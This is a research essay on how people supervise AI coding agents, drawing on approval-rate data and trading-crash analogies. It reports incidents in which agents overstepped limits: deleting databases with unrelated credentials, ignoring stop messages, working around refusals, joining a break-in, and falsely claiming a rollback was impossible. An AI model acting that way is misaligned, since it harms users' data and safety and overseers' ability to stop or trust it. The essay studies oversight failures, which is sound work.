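Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents.

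The survey relied on developers' own accounts of what they did. Its percentages are not error rates, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable. The researchers screened out 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, hasty or suspect, which probably improved the data but may have removed some genuine answers. Developers in another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), said how closely they watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and time and fatigue.

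### Which experiments can tell the explanations apart

Separating the explanations requires an experiment that changes one cause and holds the others constant. Hossain and colleagues did this for the content of the prompt. All participants judged the same number of requests without a deadline, and only the information on the screen differed. Their study therefore gives the best evidence that leaving the consequence of an action out of the prompt causes people to miss unsafe requests. It can't show how people behave after a long run of safe prompts, because half of the requests were unsafe and each participant made only 12 decisions.

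Anthropic's experiment provides evidence about the effect of the number of prompts, because some testers saw the dangerous prompt early and others saw it late. It keeps the content roughly constant, since every command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it. The survey and the code-review records can't isolate the effect of any of the three factors, because people who see more prompts also differ in experience, workload and trust.

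The hardest result to explain is that the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start of a session, when they had seen few prompts, had no reported deadline and could see the dangerous text. They may have arrived with a habit of approving, since people approve nearly every prompt in ordinary use, or they may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. An experiment could test these explanations by varying how often a dangerous request appears, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, and by giving some people something to lose. Wu and colleagues list two more hypotheses for others to test: that people look less closely as prompts pile up in a session, and that showing an action's effects improves decisions as well as confidence.

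## Usage records of how people supervise coding agents

Usage records cover far more people than experiments do, and those people are working on projects they care about. But an experimenter can plant a dangerous command and count the people who catch it, whereas nobody has marked which actions in the usage records were dangerous. The largest published set comes from Anthropic, which can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish and can also see the individual tool calls that other companies' agents make through its API.

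Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on both. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions themselves, so Anthropic's model, Claude, classified them and the researchers worked with the grouped results. The times and counts are fairly reliable, but findings about an action's risk or a user's reasons depend on Claude's judgement.

### How long an agent runs before it stops

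Anthropic measured how long Claude's turns last. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. A user who looks away for a minute will usually come back to a finished turn.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall came from a doubling of the user base and from people returning to narrower tasks after the holidays. The rise was smooth across model releases, which the company takes as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition contributed. Turn length is only a rough guide to how far an agent gets ahead of its user, since a faster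 model does more in the same time and subagents work in parallel.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* offers an outside check, using activity data from companies whose developers use Claude Code. Its median turn is one minute, the shortest its method can record, so it is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds. Its 99.9th percentile is 94 minutes, but that includes idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was involved for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Some of that gap follows from the definition of a turn, which ends at the user's next input, so a long turn is one that the user left alone.

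### From approving to interrupting

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. In older terminology, this is a move from management by consent to management by exception.

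The reading is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. A user who has turned the prompts off can no longer redirect the agent by refusing a request, so she has to interrupt it instead. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more steering. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers grant varies much more between developers than between kinds of work, which also suggests that personal style matters.

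Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The most common reasons were:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
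| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most interruptions look like ordinary steering. Preventing harm is not among the common reasons for interrupting, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. Steering is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether the same person would press the stop key before a deletion.

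Human involvement was also less common in the most complex tasks, where 67% of API tool calls had some, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### When the agent asks, and when its instructions forbid it

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. These questions are a kind of exception signal, and they need no attention from the user until they arrive. But a model won't ask for clarification when it is confident and wrong. Anthropic says Claude may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

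Instructions written by other people can also stop agents from asking questions. Many agents load skills, which are shared folders of instructions for particular kinds of task. For *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for phrases such as "without asking". They labelled 2,097 of the matching lines by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. About one skill in seventeen, or 88,000, had at least one line that reduced human control over the agent. Nearly three times as many had a line that increased it.

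In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally rather than only in specific settings such as automated tests. About a third were instructions to use a setting that suppresses permission prompts, and another 27% were instructions to skip confirmation. Many of these are harmless conveniences, such as answering "yes" in advance to a package installer. But after controlling for the amount of language about oversight, skills that ran shell commands, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening line, and they were no more likely to contain a tightening one.

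The count is probably too low. The classifier found 61% of the loosening lines in a test set, and Sanko and Tian estimate that their search phrases caught only about a third of all such lines, with a wide margin of error. However, they did not test whether agents obey these lines, and a skill cannot by itself remove a prompt that the surrounding program enforces. The most important finding for supervision is that 93% of the edited copies left the original's lines on oversight unchanged. A person who installs a skill may therefore be working under a decision about oversight that a stranger made for a different project.

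### Two readings of a 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company thinks a rate this high means many people approve prompts without reading them, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether a user reads prompts carefully. Suppose she gets 1,000 prompts, of which five are dangerous. If she reads carefully, she might refuse all five, plus 25 that were merely unhelpful. If she barely reads, she might refuse one of the five and 29 others. She approves 97% in both cases. Because most requests are harmless, approving the few dangerous ones barely changes the rate.

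OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reviews requests by Codex, the company's coding agent, to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions from internal use, 720 required leaving the sandbox and would have interrupted a user. The reviewer refused 7 of these and approved the other 99%. The reviewer makes mistakes, and OpenAI's staff may not be typical users, but the figure suggests that people would approve well over 90% of requests even if they read every one.

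Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of single actions. Users therefore don't approve everything they are shown, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean they review single actions less carefully, because a plan contains many actions. If each step of a plan independently had the same 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject a 16-step plan $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or 39%, of the time. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

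The change over time is more suggestive. Refusals fell from 7% to 3% while a growing share of users wrote rules that let some commands run without a prompt. If those rules mostly removed prompts for safe commands, the remaining requests should have been riskier and refused more often. Refusals could have fallen because users approved requests out of habit or because agents made fewer bad ones. Anthropic's posts do not explain how it counted prompts or whether the two figures cover similar users, so the comparison is weak evidence.

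Developers' own accounts partly support each reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests were all alike. Yet 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention if they really do it.

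These answers probably make the respondents look more attentive than they are. The survey also skipped the permission questions for anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, a group that may include some of the least attentive users. Refusing a request doesn't always resolve it. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

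Both interpretations are probably true. Most requests are harmless, and people stop reading them after a long run of harmless ones. The evidence that this does harm comes from other sources. The paid testers blocked 13.6% of planted commands, and Anthropic found harmful actions in flagged sessions under manual approval.

No other vendor appears to have published the share of prompts that its users approve. OpenAI's 99% is the share that a program approved. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for the coding-tool company Cursor, Gomes and McPeak likewise say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

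### Switching the prompts off

The approval rate covers only the actions that still cause a prompt, and many no longer do. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the operating system.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule, a setting that lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all active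 users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of the users who wrote rules, in which case just under a quarter of active users have a very broad rule.

Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of the agent with its protections off.

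In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% of developers said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. Yet a rule that allows all Python commands can let an agent open any file its user can open, without asking again. The people who write such rules may not be the ones who gave that answer, but one person could easily do both, because a user writes the rule while thinking about the test script she is tired of approving.

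Some supervision may move from individual actions to the finished work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted to a shared project, that agents had written and projects had accepted in May and June 2026. Of these, 55.7% had a human reviewer, ranging from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The groups for each agent were small, though, and a developer may have read the code before submitting it without leaving a trace on GitHub. A later review can catch bad code, but it comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a file while it works.

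### The 0.8%

Anthropic had Claude judge a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, each from its context. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop.

Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the API sample, or about 8,000 in total. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. An agent that made one tool call every 14 seconds for four hours a day would make about 1,000 calls a day, and about eight would be irreversible at the API's rate. The actual rate in Claude Code may differ, since the API also serves customer service, sales and finance.

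Claude could misjudge in either direction whether a call is irreversible, because it sees only the text around the call, which often doesn't show whether a backup exists. Some of the calls were probably simulations or security tests, which Anthropic cannot always identify. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sample, and long coding tasks with many file edits weigh more heavily than short tasks that end in a payment or a message. The irreversible share could rise as agents spread to other work.

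The published groupings also hide rare cases. Anthropic sorted similar calls into clusters and reported each cluster's average risk, leaving out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous practice at a single company would not appear. The sample also counts each call once, whether it emails one customer or runs a script to delete four thousand records.

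## Automated trading as an earlier case of software that outran its supervisors

Exchanges log the time, price and size of each trade, which makes their record of automated actions fuller than any that vendors have published for agents. After automated trading went badly wrong in May 2010 and August 2012, investigators could work out when the error began, when a warning appeared and what stopped it. The programs were far simpler than language models, but in both cases they completed a huge number of individually valid actions before anyone understood what was happening.

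### Five seconds in May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and share markets, reconstructs the first case. Prices were already falling that day over the Greek debt crisis when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time it used one program, set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute regardless of price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

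Volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts the company's program sold and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days later by CME Group, the operator of the futures exchange, reports that the market traded about 15,000 contracts a minute just after 2:30 p.m. Eastern time and about 50,000 a minute between 2:40 and 2:45. Because the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume, its target rose from roughly 1,300 contracts a minute to 4,500.

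The program started at 2:32. From 2:41 the price fell about 3% in four minutes. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%. By then, the buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover, although the company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

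Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* what triggered the pause. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. If executing these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points (a little over half a percent at the time), the exchange's software stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopens with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

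The five-second pause didn't depend on anyone understanding the crash, which would have taken a person longer. Software triggered it, so there was no wait for a human to react. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so nobody could carry on elsewhere. Five seconds was long enough for trading programs to cancel sell orders and place new buy orders while the price stood still. CFTC and SEC staff found that this is roughly what happened, with less pressure to sell and more interest in buying. The pause probably also broke the loop between volume and selling, since nothing traded while it lasted.

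The exact contribution of the five-second pause is uncertain because nobody can rerun the day without it. An advisory committee to the regulators thought it had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Researchers also dispute the cause of the crash. CME Group saw no sign that automated trading in its futures had caused it, though the company earns revenue from that trading. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before.

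Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. This was management by exception working as designed, but the staff needed minutes to consider whether the price data were wrong, how much they had already lost, and whether some disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Many firms withdrew from the market. Each pause was prudent for the firm that made it, but the pauses and withdrawals together left so few buyers that some shares sold for a cent.

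The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in single shares, but this did little when orders could go to other exchanges. According to CME Group, the exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting company, at 2:46:10, and the price reached one cent elsewhere at 2:47:54. CME Group had an interest in blaming the share markets, but regulators soon acted to fix the same weakness.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

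Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The account of its failure comes from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but a technician copied it to only seven of the router's eight servers,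 and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 shares in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

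Knight had a warning an hour and a half earlier. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the whole event by including them in its monitoring. A technician could have copied the missing code in far less than 89 minutes, so lack of time doesn't explain this part of the failure.

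After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to customer orders. They couldn't quickly find the source because the account collected positions from several places. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits it was meant to help staff monitor, and lagged when volume was high.

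Staff then tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC said Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Undoing a software update is a reasonable first step when trouble follows it, but those servers also still had the old code, so more customer orders set off Power Peg.

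| | Crash of 6 May 2010 | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2:32 p.m.: a company starts a sell program that ignores price | Late July: a technician misses one server. 9:30 a.m.: wrong orders begin |
| Signal | 2:41 p.m.: a steep fall in price begins | 8:01 a.m.: the first of 97 emails arrives. 9:30 a.m.: unexplained positions appear |
| Recognition | 2:45:28 p.m.: exchange software detects a possible cascade | Soon after 9:30 a.m.: staff see the positions but not their cause |
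| Stop | 2:45:28 p.m.: the same software pauses trading | About 45 minutes after the opening: the orders stop |

Knight's exposure was large because the firm took nearly all of those 45 minutes to stop the trouble after noticing it. On average, the router completed about 1,500 trades and added about $2.5 million to Knight's unwanted positions every second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where those positions collected, but no program enforced it. An automatic stop at that limit would have acted within seconds, even if the positions grew more slowly at first. One of Knight's trading groups already used software that shut down certain strategies when they passed their limits.

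Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks generated prices from leftover test data. Knight changed the controls on that system but didn't ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

### Price moves that end before anyone can react

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for much shorter events in share prices. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) gives their definition of a crash as a price that falls at least ten times in a row, by at least 0.8% in total, within 1,500 milliseconds. They counted upward spikes in the same way. An earlier version of the work, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day across the market.

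In the trading data Johnson and colleagues studied, extreme events became frequent among crashes lasting less than about 650 milliseconds and spikes lasting less than about 950 milliseconds. They take this as a sign of an abrupt change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. They argue that trading at these speeds differs in kind from slower trading, because people can no longer step in while an event is happening.

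The number of these events is better established than their cause. Johnson and colleagues chose the 1,500-millisecond limit to study events faster than typical human reactions, so the finding that people could not have intervened follows from the definition. A 0.8% move in one share may do little harm. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares 2007 and 2008 with 2014 and 2021, notes that the mechanisms are still disputed and that the behaviour of human traders is one candidate. Even so, the events show that a market can keep functioning through thousands of episodes too fast for a human to veto. Exchanges manage this by limiting in advance what any order can do.

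### Limits before the order, halts after it

Pre-trade limits reject an order before it reaches the market, but a limit on each action doesn't catch harm that comes from the total. In May 2010, CME Group's software refused any single E-mini order above 2,000 contracts. It also had a price band, which refused buy orders more than 12 points above the last trade and sell orders more than 12 points below it, and it slowed down connections that sent too many messages. These controls catch typing errors, but the mutual fund company's program could pass them all because it sold 75,000 contracts in many smaller orders at market prices. Knight's router also had a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price. That limit didn't stop millions of orders at ordinary prices, and it didn't apply to the 212 orders that set off the failure.

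The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to set limits on their overall financial exposure, block orders that would exceed those limits, and screen out duplicate orders. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the router failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

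A kill switch immediately cuts a malfunctioning system off from the market. Knight had no procedure for halting its router when it behaved abnormally. A switch that a person had to press might not have saved the firm, because the staff who could see the positions spent the time looking for the cause. They would also have needed a rule requiring them to halt the router before diagnosing the problem.

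Trading halts apply across the whole market. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules that stopped trading in a share for five minutes on every US exchange if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Sellers could then no longer move to another exchange during a halt, as Accenture's sellers had done.

Market-wide halts are older. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, from the American stock exchange IEX, traces them to the crash of October 1987 and says they were triggered only once before 2020, in 1997. They were not triggered on 6 May 2010, because the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and the lowest threshold was 10%. The thresholds are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. According to *Wall St circuit breaker trading halts*, a guide from the broker Stake, the first two stop trading for at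 least 15 minutes and the third stops it for the rest of the day. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) records that the pandemic had set off the 7% halt four times that year by 23 March.

A fifteen-minute trading pause gives people time to read the news and change their minds, while a five-second pause is long enough only for programs to send new orders. It is less clear how much either helps. Data from London and Japan suggest that pauses can keep trouble from spreading between shares in a falling market, and that they help thinly traded shares by giving buyers time to arrive. The benefit is smaller for very volatile shares during a general fall, when a pause is most needed.

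### What exchanges have that agents usually lack

A futures exchange can stop all trading in a contract because every trade passes through its computers. Stocks trade in many places, but regulators and exchanges share the power to halt them. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains, for example, that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, can suspend trading outside the exchanges when a stock's main exchange halts it. An office agent may delete records on its user's server, send mail through one company and make payments through another. No single authority can pause all three, although the user's employer could build a narrower form of this control by sending every tool call through one program that can hold or limit it.

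Orders also have a standard form that specifies the product, the quantity, whether to buy or sell, and usually the price. A simple program can therefore add up a firm's orders and compare the total with a limit without knowing why the firm is trading. Some agent actions, such as payments, are almost as easy to check, but the text of a shell command often doesn't show how much it could destroy.

Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40 p.m. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Cancellation works because the exchange knows both parties to a trade and can reverse it for both. But the possibility of cancellation had worried firms that afternoon, because a firm that bought from one party and sold to another could be left holding shares if only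 the sale was cancelled.

The rule also depends on the price being obviously wrong. Knight's trades were mistakes because Knight had not meant to make them, and a test based on price can't detect that. An agent's wrong deletions are similarly hard to detect because they look just like correct ones.

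## Incidents in which an agent's irreversible actions outran its user

No one records agents' mistakes as systematically as exchanges record trades. Most accounts come from users who posted about the incidents afterwards and from companies with reason to defend themselves. Four cases are documented well enough to compare when the trouble began, when the user noticed and what ended it.

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database during a freeze on all changes. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, while she messaged it to stop. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. In September 2026 Meta's agent Muse agreed to sell a keyboard on behalf of Matt Robb, a gadget reviewer in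 Toronto, and sent the buyer to his home.

| | PocketOS | OpenClaw | Replit | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong step | Agent decides to delete a storage volume to fix a login problem | Program drops the user's order to wait | Agent runs database commands during the freeze | Agent accepts an offer and gives out the address |
| Harm | Database and backups gone in nine seconds | More than 200 emails deleted | Records of over 1,200 executives deleted | Stranger waits outside from about 9:15 to 9:38 p.m. |
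| User notices | Within 10 minutes | By 6:00 p.m., during the deletions | After the deletion | After the buyer has left |
| Stop | None possible | After 6:03 p.m., at the machine itself | None possible | None, as the user didn't know |
| Recovery | Three days later, apparently complete | Probably possible from the trash | By 18 July, through a rollback | Buyer placated, but he still has the address |

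### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account of the PocketOS case is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Crane wrote it on a Saturday, about the previous afternoon, and placed the deletion one day after a 23 April announcement by Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion therefore happened on Friday 24 April 2026.

Crane's agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it found a credential that didn't match and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume. The deletion required an access token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway one command, and Railway,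 without asking for confirmation, erased the volume that held the live database. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked him to approve the command.

Within ten minutes Crane was writing publicly to Railway's chief executive. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they had disappeared too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

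More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By 27 April it had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which reproduces Crane's post thanking the company. According to Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable on the customer's screen. The deletion was therefore reversible, but Crane didn't know that during the weekend, when his customers needed the records.

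Abdelwahab also explains why the deletion took effect at once. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the person could undo the request. When a program requested the deletion, Railway erased the volume immediately, because automated deployment scripts relied on requests being carried out as sent. That was reasonable when the requests came from scripts written and tested beforehand, but the agent used the same route for a decision it had just made. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and also delays the deletion of backups.

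### Stop messages that did not stop anything

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, so she connected it to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. She explains in a post reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2026) that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses a long conversation to fit the model's input limit. The condensed version left out her instruction.

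Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. TechBriefly (2026) reports a loss of more than 200 emails. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes another exchange, in which Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent until she had killed all the processes on the machine.

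Yue was paying attention, understood what was happening and objected while there was still mail to save, so in most respects she was a better supervisor than the people in the experiments. Her objections failed because they were only more text for the model to read. The screenshot doesn't show whether the model received them and carried on, or whether the program held them until the agent finished its turn. In McCandlish's experiment, too, the stop signal took the same slow route as every other command. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model.

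At least one of the agent's commands moved messages to the trash. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored them.

### A freeze without a lock

Fortune (2025) reports that the Replit agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the model and not a lock in the software, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit also began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

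A planning mode helps only if the software enforces it. Crane mentions a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025, after which the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug in how its planning mode enforced its limits.

The agent then sent Lemkin messages falsely stating that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post on 18 July 2025 (reproduced in LatestLY, 2025). Replit had documented that a rollback covers database changes (quoted in The Stack, 2025). Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

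Newspapers quoted the confessions that the Replit and PocketOS agents produced when their users questioned them. The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. Its account fits the other facts, but such confessions are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because a model writes its explanation from the conversation, which by then includes an angry user's accusation. The Replit agent was also wrong about the rollback.

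### A standing permission

The keyboard sale took hours. Robb described it to the Associated Press in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). When he connected Muse to his Facebook Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, he chose "always allow". He assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address.

Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address* describes Robb's screenshots. The buyer received the address and said he would try to come that evening between 8 and 10. He arrived at about 9:15, sent several messages and left at 9:38. Muse had answered him "Yep, I'm here!" while Robb knew nothing about the visit. It then told Robb that the buyer had left angry and posted a negative rating. It had also apologized to the buyer in Robb's name and offered to complete the sale on another day.

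Robb and the buyer later made amends, and Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps. According to Mint (2026), Meta maintains that Muse broke no privacy controls and says it will make the permission prompt clearer.

A standing permission is like a script that chooses its targets after the user approves it. Robb made one decision before there was any buyer, and it covered every later offer and message. Muse asks before sensitive actions by default, but the user can approve all future cases at once, when he knows least about them.

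### Twelve hundred agents

The cases above each involved one user and one agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents it counted joined the attack, according to its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person about 194 hours.

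OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, also from August 2026, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. With a lag that long, the speed of a single action matters little, because the agents could have worked at half their pace and still finished before OpenAI knew.

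### What 290 reports of file damage add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers a broader collection than the four cases that made the news, which aren't a representative sample. It covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about 13 coding agents. Most are complaints on GitHub, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a government list of software vulnerabilities. The researchers classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as flaws that hadn't yet caused harm. They labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label the whole set and reviewed its output.

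The researchers counted the user's review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. Approval was automatic in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, so six must fall into both groups. The researchers attributed a role to the model in 168 reports and to the program around it in 218, and many reports had several causes.

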